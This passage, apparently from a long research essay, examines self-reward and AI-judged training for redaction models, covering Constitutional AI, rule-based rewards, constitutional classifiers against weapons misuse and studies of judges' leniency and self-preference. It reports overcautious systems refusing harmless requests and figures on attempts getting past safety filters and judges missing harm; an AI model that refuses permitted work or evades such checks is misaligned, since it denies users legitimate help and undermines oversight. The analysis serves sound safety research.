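The proof assumes that the best policy for the training objective is among those the model can represent, and that a tuning parameter of the update shrinks as n grows. It also assumes that two quantities stay above zero. The first, c, is the lowest probability the policy gives to its most likely output, over all inputs and rounds. The second, γ, is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely output and the second most likely.

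Let y* be the final policy's likeliest output for an input. After T rounds, the share of inputs for which the policy gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less is, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

1 / (γδ√n) × [ 1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here κ_0 measures how spread out the initial model's output probabilities are. It is the average, over inputs, of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely output. A model that always produces the same output for a given input has a κ_0 of 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 outputs has a κ_0 of 1,000. Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail if κ_0 is about as large as n. But the term containing κ_0 shrinks exponentially over several rounds, and they conclude that repeating the training overcomes a poor initial model.

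The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because c also covers the initial model. This means κ_0 cannot exceed 1/c, so the term that shrinks was never larger than the one that remains. A very undecided initial model still loosens the bound through c, no matter how many rounds follow.

More importantly for redaction, the theorem shows only that the policy will come to give high probability to its own favourite output, whether or not that output is correct. If a model is 99% certain that it should leave a victim's name visible, this input adds only 1.01 to the average that defines κ_0. That is almost the lowest possible value, so under the theorem it counts as an excellent start. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to explicit grading, because a model's written judgment of an output can disagree with the probability the model gives that output.

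### Win rates and rare misses

None of these experiments tested redaction or reported a miss rate. They measured accuracy or how often one answer beat another, and rare errors barely change these averages. Suppose self-reward makes a redactor's documents easier to read but doubles the share that expose a name, from 1% to 2%. Even if every additional leak turns a win into a loss, the win rate falls by only one percentage point. That is less than the standard error, which is about 1.7 points with 805 test cases and a win rate of about 60%. A gain as large as SERL's 7.5 points would more than offset the drop and hide the extra leaks.

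The doubling would still matter far more than the improvement in style. Over 10,000 documents, it would expose at least 100 more names. If exposing one name is as bad as 100 needless masks, that is as bad as at least 10,000 needless masks.

Training on preference pairs also discards how much worse one error is than another, because a DPO pair records which output received the higher grade but not by how much. A judge might grade a redaction that exposes a name far lower than one that merely hides a harmless word. If each becomes the rejected output in its own pair, the pairs don't record that difference.

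### Why agreement and certainty ignore costs

A more basic limitation is that agreement and certainty treat "mask" and "leave" symmetrically. Swapping the two labels in every output wouldn't change any of the rewards, so the reward can't distinguish a miss from a false alarm, whatever the cost ratio.

If a policy leaves an item visible in 97 of 100 outputs and masks it in the other three, majority voting gives a reward of 1 to each of the 97 and 0 to each of the three. He et al. show that training to the optimum on these rewards would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current policy. This factor is the same whether the majority masks the item or leaves it visible, and it doesn't depend on the cost of an error. They also prove that repeated training drives the probability of the majority answer to 1, provided that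 answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely.

If the 3% matches the item's real chance of being sensitive, the item should be masked at any cost ratio above about 32. Majority voting discards the information in the votes that is needed for this decision. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that majority voting reduces the whole distribution of answers to a single label. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer has a majority, which is often not the case when misses are very costly.

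Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random variation due to small samples from bias in the majority itself. More samples reduce the variation, but the bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

Certainty has the same symmetry. If a redactor chooses between only two labels and gives "mask" a probability of p, the self-certainty of that choice is

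−½ ln(4p(1 − p))

| Probability of "mask" | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.76 |
| 3% | 1.08 |
| 30% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 97% | 1.08 |
| 99.9% | 2.76 |

Suppose the model finds a clue in a document that a name belongs to a victim, and raises its probability from 3% to 30%. The reward falls from 1.08 to 0.09. If the model overlooks the clue and settles on 0.1%, the reward rises to 2.76. At a cost ratio of 100, only the higher-reward output exposes the name.

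Rewarding agreement can preserve a cautious rule that the policy already follows. If earlier training has taught a redactor to mask every item with more than a 1% chance of being sensitive, "mask" will win the vote on those items and the reward will reinforce it. But the cost ratio behind that rule comes from the earlier training, and the vote can't correct it if it's wrong. With explicit grading, a developer can write the costs into the grading prompt, much as Constitutional AI uses written principles to guide a model's feedback.

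## Training from written principles

Training on a model's judgments under written rules is older than the self-reward loop. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm using 16 short principles, called a constitution, instead of human labels of harmful answers. They started from a model that they had trained with human feedback to be helpful but had not trained to refuse anything.

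### The two stages of Constitutional AI

In the first stage, the model corrects itself.

1. The helpful model answers a request meant to provoke harmful content.
2. It criticises its answer under a principle drawn at random.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism, then repeats both steps with new principles until there are four revisions.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

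The second stage is reinforcement learning.

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request.
2. A feedback model, usually a plain pretrained one, reads a principle and chooses between the answers. Its probabilities for the two options become the label.
3. A preference model learns from these labels to score any answer.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model, using the preference model's score as the reward.

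The method is only partly self-reward. Models supplied all 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but people supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness and wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and 42,496 of the harmful requests. The method resembles training against a frozen judge, because the preference model doesn't change during reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favored the new assistant, because the workers were told to prefer an answer that explained the assistant's objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older assistant had learned from workers who often rewarded evasion, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the new instructions probably lowered its score.

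They cared about evasion because an assistant that answers "I don't know" to everything is harmless but useless, like a redactor that masks every word. The new assistant was almost never evasive, but with too much training it became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Although the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, the first revision nearly always removed most of the harmful content. That is a good result for a chatbot, but a redactor that removes most of the victims' names still exposes the victims whose names it misses.

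Bai and colleagues also found that the feedback model's probabilities made much better labels when they weren't rounded to 0 or 1. When the model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always extreme, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave the best results. But like DPO pairs, these limited labels contain little information about how much worse one error is than another. The principles don't supply this information either if they are only instructions to choose the less harmful answer.

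### AI feedback against human feedback

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI feedback, so it couldn't show how well one replaces the other. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared the two directly. A large model labelled pairs of answers, and a much smaller model trained on the resulting rewards. Human raters then compared the trained models with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning.

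| Source of the reward | Summaries: preferred to baseline | Helpful dialogue: preferred to baseline | Answers rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 64% |
| Human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| Labels from a larger model | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| Labels from a model of the same size | 68% | – | – |
| Direct scores from a model of the same size | 74% | 66% | – |

In the last row, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, with no preference model in between. For helpful dialogue, this judge was the same checkpoint as the starting policy, so a frozen copy of a model can improve that model, as judged by human raters. Human ratings are better evidence for self-reward than win rates judged by another language model. The researchers also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

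The 88% is harder to interpret. A refusal counts as a harmless answer, so the rate doesn't measure how much of the gain came from refusing requests that the model should have answered. The other 12% of answers were still harmful. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem as bias, because AI feedback replaces the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does, and the difference affects training.

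### Rules as separate questions

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge to decide what harm is. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke OpenAI-style safety policies into narrow yes-or-no statements, for instance that an answer refuses the request or that it criticises the user. They had observed that language models judge such statements more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. The reward for an answer is

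R = R_helpful + w_1φ_1 + w_2φ_2 + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, φ_i is the grader's probability that statement i is true, and w_i is its weight. The weights come from a fitting procedure that makes R rank sample answers in the order the policy requires. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's prompts.

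The main comparison was with a model trained on human safety labels. Human evaluators judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

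The F1 score weights the first two columns equally and ranks the rules first, but the order reverses when an unsafe answer is much worse than a needless refusal. The test had 283 harmless requests and 70 harmful ones. With the rules, the model gave about 10 unsafe answers, compared with none with the human labels, and made about 35 fewer needless refusals. The rules are therefore better only if an unsafe answer is less than about four times as bad as a needless refusal. The human-labelled model's lack of unsafe answers could be partly luck, since zero failures in a test of this size is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. Even at that rate, it would still be the better model if an unsafe answer were 100 times as bad as a needless refusal.

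The first model trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the test, and so got a perfect safety score. Mu and colleagues traced this to the training data, where too few of the low-rated answers to harmless requests were refusals. They had to add more of these by hand before the model was usable.

They also tried setting the weights by hand. An ideal answer received 1, an unacceptable but harmless one such as a needless refusal received −1/3, and disallowed content received −1. Relative to the ideal answer, disallowed content was therefore penalized only 1.5 times as much as a needless refusal. Multiplying all these weights by ten keeps that ratio but gives the rules more influence relative to R_helpful. With the heavier weights, 98.6% of a medium-sized model's answers were free of disallowed content, compared with 94.5% with the fitted weights, but the share of harmless requests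 it answered fell from 93.7% to 87.7%. A developer can therefore reduce misses, while accepting more false alarms, by changing a few numbers, without collecting new labels.

The quality of the grader also mattered. The smallest grader judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests but were about as safe, so a weak grader mostly caused false alarms in this experiment. This may not hold in redaction, where a weak grader may fail to recognise a name.

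### Rules that the policy also reads

By the end of 2024, OpenAI was teaching the rules to the policy as well. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models on the text of its safety specifications and taught them to reason about the relevant passages before answering. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, explains that during reinforcement learning a judge model scores each answer against the specification, and the score is the reward. Training on the text spares the policy from having to infer the rules from its rewards. But if the policy and the judge misread a rule in the same way, the reward will reinforce the misreading.

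Anthropic instead moved from short rules to longer explanations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the company's 2023 guidelines to situations they didn't mention. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that the January 2026 replacement relies more on principles and reasons but keeps some hard constraints, including a ban on helping with bioweapons. A hard constraint is equivalent to a cost ratio so large that no benefit can outweigh the error.

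Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) also explains that Claude uses the constitution to write training data and rank possible answers, and that Anthropic can use this material to train later versions of Claude. An earlier version of the model thus judges answers used to train a later one, so self-reward under written rules is current practice at a leading laboratory.

### Filters trained on written rules

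Anthropic built a set of filters to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is the closest case to redaction in how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. Passing one useful set of instructions could contribute to mass deaths, while blocking a harmless chemistry question annoys a student. The filters screen requests and answers and stop exchanges that look dangerous, but they don't train the policy.

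*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a constitution that lists permitted categories, such as school chemistry, and forbidden ones. A language model writes requests and answers for every category, and the classifiers learn from these texts. The model writes each text for a given category, so that category serves as the label and no judge has to notice the harm afterwards. A developer of a redactor could similarly have a model write documents around names chosen in advance. But the method covers only the categories that someone thought to list. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier of the same type, records the category behind every training example so that its developers can trace a failure to a rule and generate more examples for that rule.

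The first prototype was weighted so heavily toward safety that it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues improved it by expanding the list of permitted categories and choosing new thresholds. In an automated test, the share of attempts that got past the safeguards fell from 86% without the classifiers to below 5% with them. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system used 23.7% more compute.

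The researchers set the thresholds by capping false alarms (at most an extra 0.5% on one set of ordinary conversations, for example) and then catching as many harmful exchanges as the caps allowed. This avoids having to state how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm, but it still implies a ratio. Suppose 10 in a million conversations are serious attempts of the kind in the test. The classifiers would prevent about 8 harmful answers and cause 3,800 extra refusals, or roughly 470 refusals for each harmful answer prevented. That is worth doing only if a harmful answer is more than about 470 times as bad as an extra refusal, which is plausible for weapons of mass destruction.

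A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, considerably reduced the computation the filters need. They first replaced the separate filters for requests and answers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. They then put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it to screen all traffic. In the final system, this first screen is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal activations that Claude already produces while writing.

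| System | Compute cost (older system = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 test attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The two-stage design works because a false alarm from the first screen wastes only some computing time if the second classifier lets the exchange through. The first threshold can therefore be very low, and the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic although the system refuses only 0.05%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where small, fast classifiers select what a slower reasoning model should examine.

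The savings in compute are clear, but the evidence on missed harm is weaker. Testers found one serious failure in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's failure rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. They caught more harm by combining the probe with a classifier than by combining two classifiers, so a second detector is more useful if it is a different kind from the first.

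### A probability or a verdict

The classifiers block answers but don't shape the model that writes them. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, November 2026) used a judge of this general type as the reward. Jev is a commercial model that returns only the probability of an answer to a fixed question, here whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm. The judge is separate from the policy, so this isn't self-reward, but the study isolates a choice that also arises when a model judges itself, which is whether to use the judge's probability as the reward or round it to a verdict first.

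The researchers trained two small models with GRPO. In one version, the reward on harmful requests was 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm. In a second, it was a verdict of 1 if p was below 50% and 0 otherwise. A third used 1 − p and added a score for helpfulness on other requests. Each cell gives the results of two training runs.

| Reward | Llama: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama: win rate against starting model | Qwen: harmful requests fulfilled | Qwen: win rate against starting model |
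|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 50% | 24.0% | 50% |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 16.3%, 16.7% | 27.5%, 33.9% | – | – |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 22.7%, 34.1% | 5.3%, 4.7% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 59.4%, 53.2% | 2.7%, 11.7% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

On Llama, using the probability as the reward worked better than using the verdict, though only slightly in one of the two runs. This is partly because verdicts more often give every answer in a group the same reward, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. For harmful requests, all eight answers had the same reward in 92% of groups with verdicts and in 70% to 75% with probabilities.

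Training with verdicts also increased the share of harmful answers that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence, even though the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests on the benchmark. This second difference between the rewards is more worrying for anyone who relies on overall safety scores. Using another model as a reference, the researchers found that the share rose from 2.4% to 3.9% of answers to harmful requests in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. With the probability reward, it fell from 1.5% to 0.5% and from 1.7% to 1.3%.

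Both rewards made the models less helpful. The added helpfulness score more than reversed this loss on Llama and recovered most of it on Qwen, but it didn't reliably prevent needless refusals. Before training, Qwen refused 17.9% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After the two runs with the helpfulness score, it refused 70.2% and 26.6%.

Jev's high-confidence errors were also all misses, the more serious kind of error in this setting. It passed 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful with high confidence, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one.

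Stronger judges didn't solve the problem. In an audit of responses from the end of training, Jev had confidently passed ten that human annotators labelled harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. The ten are borderline cases, since the two annotators often disagreed and did not both label any of the ten harmful. Still, these are the cases where consulting a better model would have to help.

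### What a written rule adds

Unlike agreement or certainty, a written rule can penalize an exposed name more than a needless mask. As with decision thresholds, it is probably better to let ordinary software weight the two errors. The judge then only has to answer narrow questions like those of Mu and colleagues, such as whether a given name is still visible.

Heavier weights can compensate for some of the judge's errors. Suppose the rule deducts 100 points for each exposed name and 1 point for each needless mask, and the judge detects a random 60% of the exposed names. The average deduction per exposed name is then 60 points, so the policy learns to behave as if an exposed name were 60 times as bad as a needless mask, not 100 times. A developer who knows the detection rate can restore the average to 100 by raising the deduction to about 167 points.

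This works only if the judge's misses are random. A rule can help a judge that sometimes skips words, for instance by making it check every capitalised word in turn. Bai and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made larger models better at identifying harm. But a judge that checks "Jordan" and mistakes the name for the country will deduct nothing for leaving it visible, whether the rule sets the deduction at 100 points or 10,000. It will also deduct a point from any redaction that masks the name, because it counts the mask as a false alarm.

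## Which errors a self-judge fails to notice

A self-judge can approve a letter with "Jordan" left visible for three reasons. It may be lenient and accept most outputs, whichever model wrote them. It may prefer its own outputs to equally good ones from another model. Or it may miss the error because the misunderstanding that made it leave the name visible also makes the result look right. Studies of judges often don't separate these failures, although leniency affects any system that relies on a model's grades, while the other two arise only when a model grades itself.

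*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgment bias, in which something irrelevant such as length or tone sways the verdict, from judgment error, in which the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess the output. A developer can sometimes remove a bias by hiding the irrelevant cue, but this doesn't give the judge knowledge it lacks.

### Leniency towards all outputs

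In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured the leniency of language-model judges using 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same 14 then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled all the comments from six of the models. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the comments the experts labelled valid but less than 25% of those they labelled invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less lenient and caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge.

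Overall accuracy hides this weakness. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that recognises 96% of valid comments and 25% of invalid ones is right about 91% of the time. A judge that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Accuracy would also be misleading for a judge checking a competent redactor, since most of the redactor's documents contain no leak.

The judges also tended to overlook the same comments. More than a quarter of the invalid ones got past all 14 judges. If each judge had caught a random 20%, only about 4% would have got past them all. This limits what a jury of models can achieve. The best voting rule Jain and colleagues found caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments.

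They had more success in correcting the judges' overall approval rates. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of valid outputs and a share b of invalid ones. If a share g of a model's outputs is valid, the judge will approve

P = g × a + (1 − g) × b

of them. Jain and colleagues estimated g, a and b for all the models together, using the human labels to anchor the estimates. Without any labels, their estimate of g was off by up to 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five models, the largest error on the remaining one averaged 1.2 points. The labels weren't especially cheap, as each model had written between about 870 and 1,230 comments, and labelling five of the six sets took an estimated 200 hours of work.

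The correction would be risky for a self-judge because it assumes the judge accepts invalid outputs at the same rate whichever model wrote them. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of other models' invalid ones. If it approves 91.8% of its own outputs, the correction implies that 80% of them are valid. But if it accepts 85% of its own invalid outputs, the true share is only 62%. Even an accurate correction gives only the proportion of invalid outputs, whereas a reward has to identify which ones are invalid.

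### Preference for one's own outputs

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models judging news summaries favoured their own, and that this preference was stronger in models better at recognising their own writing. The finding was hard to interpret because a model that writes better summaries should prefer them. Later studies therefore used answer keys or independent judges to identify cases where a model preferred its own answer even though the alternative was better.

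In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues objected that this still confuses self-preference with difficulty. If a judge answered a question wrongly itself, it may pick the wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. They added a control that replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only a preference for the judge's answer beyond this control counts as genuine self-preference. They reran four earlier studies with the control, covering 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded it. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance.

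Some self-preference remained on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B rated its own wrong answers 62% likely, on average, to be the better answer, about 19 percentage points higher than it rated other models' wrong answers. On news summaries, however, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less often than those of other models.

The objection is convincing about the cause, but it does little to support self-reward. Qwen2.5-72B still gave other models' wrong answers a probability of about 43%. A judge with no self-preference would therefore still be unreliable on the questions it gets wrong, and a policy that grades itself makes its errors on those same questions.

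Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality in another way, by comparing only answers that were about equally good. They tested 20 models on 100 prompts and used scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to match the answers. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of cases, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three were close to neutral. A developer therefore can't assume that a particular model favours itself, or correct for self-preference by lowering all its grades by a standard amount.

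Style can also reveal who wrote an answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this by having ten recent models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so that the judges graded selections containing no model's writing. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average grades. This preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that each gave at least 81% of their grades at two neighbouring points of the scale.

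The preference returned when the judges were told who had made each selection. All ten gave higher grades to selections labelled "your own selection" than to those labelled as another language model's. The averages were about 4.9 and 4.5 on a seven-point scale, and whether the label was true made almost no difference. A self-rewarding system can avoid this bias simply by not telling the judge where the output came from.

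A redaction judge is more likely to answer narrow questions than to give an overall grade. The most relevant evidence for this format comes from *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), which tested 12 judges on criteria that software can check, such as whether an output contains no commas or passes a particular programming test. The study measured how often each judge wrongly passed outputs on criteria they had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

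A judge's ratio is the share of its own failures that it passes divided by the share of other models' failures that it passes. A ratio of 20 could mean that it passes 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models'. For simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically distinguishable from 1. For programming tests, several judges had ratios close to 1, while GPT-5's was about 20 even though it judged 97% of the tests correctly overall. GPT-5's ratio may be high partly because it fails mainly on harder tests, where any judge would struggle, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty.

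They also found that judges showed slightly more self-preference when they assessed one criterion at a time than when they assessed all of them together, which is a drawback of the narrow questions recommended earlier. Both formats still produced much less self-preference than asking a judge to choose between two outputs. On a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit. "A name is still visible" describes a fault, so it may be worth trying "every name is masked" for a redaction judge instead.

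### Blindness to one's own errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this failure on questions about medical images. Six small open-weight models answered questions from five datasets, and each then judged in a new session whether its answers were correct. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

To separate a judge's blindness to its own errors from general leniency, the researchers had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model wrote them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how easily judges in general accepted each model's errors, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when it was the judge's own, for all six models. For a judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers, this would mean accepting about 70% to 90% of its own.

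Seeing a plausible answer could still have swayed the judges, so Jin and colleagues had the models answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer contained the same error or a compatible one. A second attempt by the same model is thus far from an independent check, even when the model can't see its first answer.

More specific questions helped somewhat. In one experiment, the model identified a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong approvals but also 12.1% of the correct ones. In the same way, a redaction judge could check whether "Jordan" speaks or travels anywhere in the letter before deciding whether it is a person. But such checks need an alternative interpretation to test, and a model that has never considered that Jordan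 might be a person may not produce one.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, examined whether models fail to correct their errors because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then measured how often the model still reached the correct result. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

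A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. These models could correct many of the errors when they appeared in the user's message, but didn't when the errors appeared in their own answers.

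Tsui traces this blind spot to the examples used to fine-tune models. In five common collections, the typical answer contains no words like "wait" or "however" that signal a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors being corrected reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, without any training.

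The 64.5% figure probably overstates how much this kind of blind spot affects self-reward, because a judge usually receives the output in the user's message, where models correct errors more often. But tests with inserted errors don't show how well a model detects mistakes it makes itself. When Tsui took natural errors that models had left uncorrected and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct many of the others. A judge might do better because it only has to notice that something is wrong, whereas these models had to reach the correct answer.

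### Noticing what is absent

A miss is an omission, since the redactor has failed to mask something it should have. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and models detect omissions and other errors. They took sound step-by-step arguments about moral situations shown in images, then removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. People noticed 39.4% of the omissions, but about two-thirds of the contradictions and inventions.

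For models, the result depended heavily on the prompt. A generic prompt asked whether the argument contained an error. A second defined the three kinds of error and asked which, if any, was present. A third added an instruction to check for a missing premise.

| Prompt | Omissions detected | Contradictions detected | Inventions detected | Sound arguments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
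| With definitions | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

Adding definitions clearly helped, because the judge detected far more omissions without flagging more sound arguments. Whether the third prompt is better than the second depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a redaction judge had the same rates when screening documents, a miss were 100 times as bad as a wrongly rejected document, and no document contained more than one miss. Switching to the third prompt would then be worthwhile only if more than about 2.7% of the documents contained a miss.

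Park and colleagues also ran the detection test five times on each argument in a smaller set. On average, a run detected 28.4% of the omissions. If the failures had been random, five runs would have found about 81% of the omissions at least once, but they found only 42%. The judge therefore missed most of the omissions consistently, and repeating the same question wouldn't reveal them.

Park and colleagues' explanation is that a reader can point to a contradiction or invention in the text, but not to an omission. Redaction is easier in this respect because a missed name is still in the text. Models can be very good at finding such items when they search for them. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that, in a test on clinical notes from children's cancer care, DeepSeek V3.2 found 98.3% of the labelled identifiers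 with 2,264 false alarms, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a similar share with 679. These figures may be too favourable because the human labels also missed some identifiers.

But a visible item helps only if the judge recognises it as sensitive. A judge will probably notice a full name that the redactor skipped on page 40, though it may miss "Jordan" or a job title that only one person in the town holds. In those cases the judge has to detect that a mask is missing, which is closer to the task that Park and colleagues studied.

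The judge also has to look at the unmasked text. *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026) describes a verifier that reviews candidate home addresses and identification numbers found by an earlier stage. It can keep or drop them but can't add new ones. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but a judge that worked this way would never detect a miss.

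### The detection rate of a redaction judge

Few studies directly measure how many of its own misses a redactor notices, and the closest ones use a different model as the judge or measure something else. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a system that California prosecutors use to hide a suspect's race when deciding whether to bring charges. GPT-4.1 redacts the police reports, and for the test GPT-5.5 searched the redacted reports for missed items. Because the two models might share "systematic blind spots", the researchers used human labels for a sample of reports to correct GPT-5.5's findings. They estimate that 3.3% of the redacted narratives still contained a name, a mention of race or a description of skin colour. This figure measures how often the redactor fails, but it doesn't show how many of those failures the redactor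 would notice itself.

A different detector can find what the original one missed. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that a language model working with human reviewers found 201 tutoring messages with personal information that the original software had left visible, including 159 with names. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026), a study of edited texts, the researchers chose GPT-4.1 in advance as their main judge of whether facts and fluency survived. GPT-4.1 failed a control test on the unedited texts, so they drew no conclusions from the judges. They weren't testing for missed identifiers, but the same kind of control would be useful for a redaction judge.

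A model's recall could be a very poor substitute for a direct measurement of its detection rate. Suppose a redactor masks 98% of 10,000 sensitive items and leaves 200 visible. A separate judge that also detects 98% of sensitive items, and whose errors are unrelated to the redactor's, would detect 196 of them. If the judge is the same model and repeats its error on 79% of the misses, as the medical models did when they answered again, it would detect only 42. Its detection rate would be 21%, even though its recall on the original documents might still be 98%.

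That figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it is similar to the results for the medical models, which rejected 29% of their own wrong answers, and the programming judges, most of which caught fewer than 25% of invalid comments. It is also below the 33% needed in the earlier calibration example to keep the model from leaving sensitive items visible. Many of the judges in these studies were small or date from 2024 and 2025, so the best current models may notice more.

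The detection rate also depends on why the redactor misses items. Suppose a judge notices 90% of the items that the redactor overlooked, but only 10% of those that the redactor wrongly considered harmless. If the misses are split evenly between the two, the judge detects 50% of them. If a more careful redactor overlooks so few items that they make up only a tenth of its misses, the judge detects only 18%, so a better redactor can be worse at judging its own remaining errors.

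## How the judge's errors steer training

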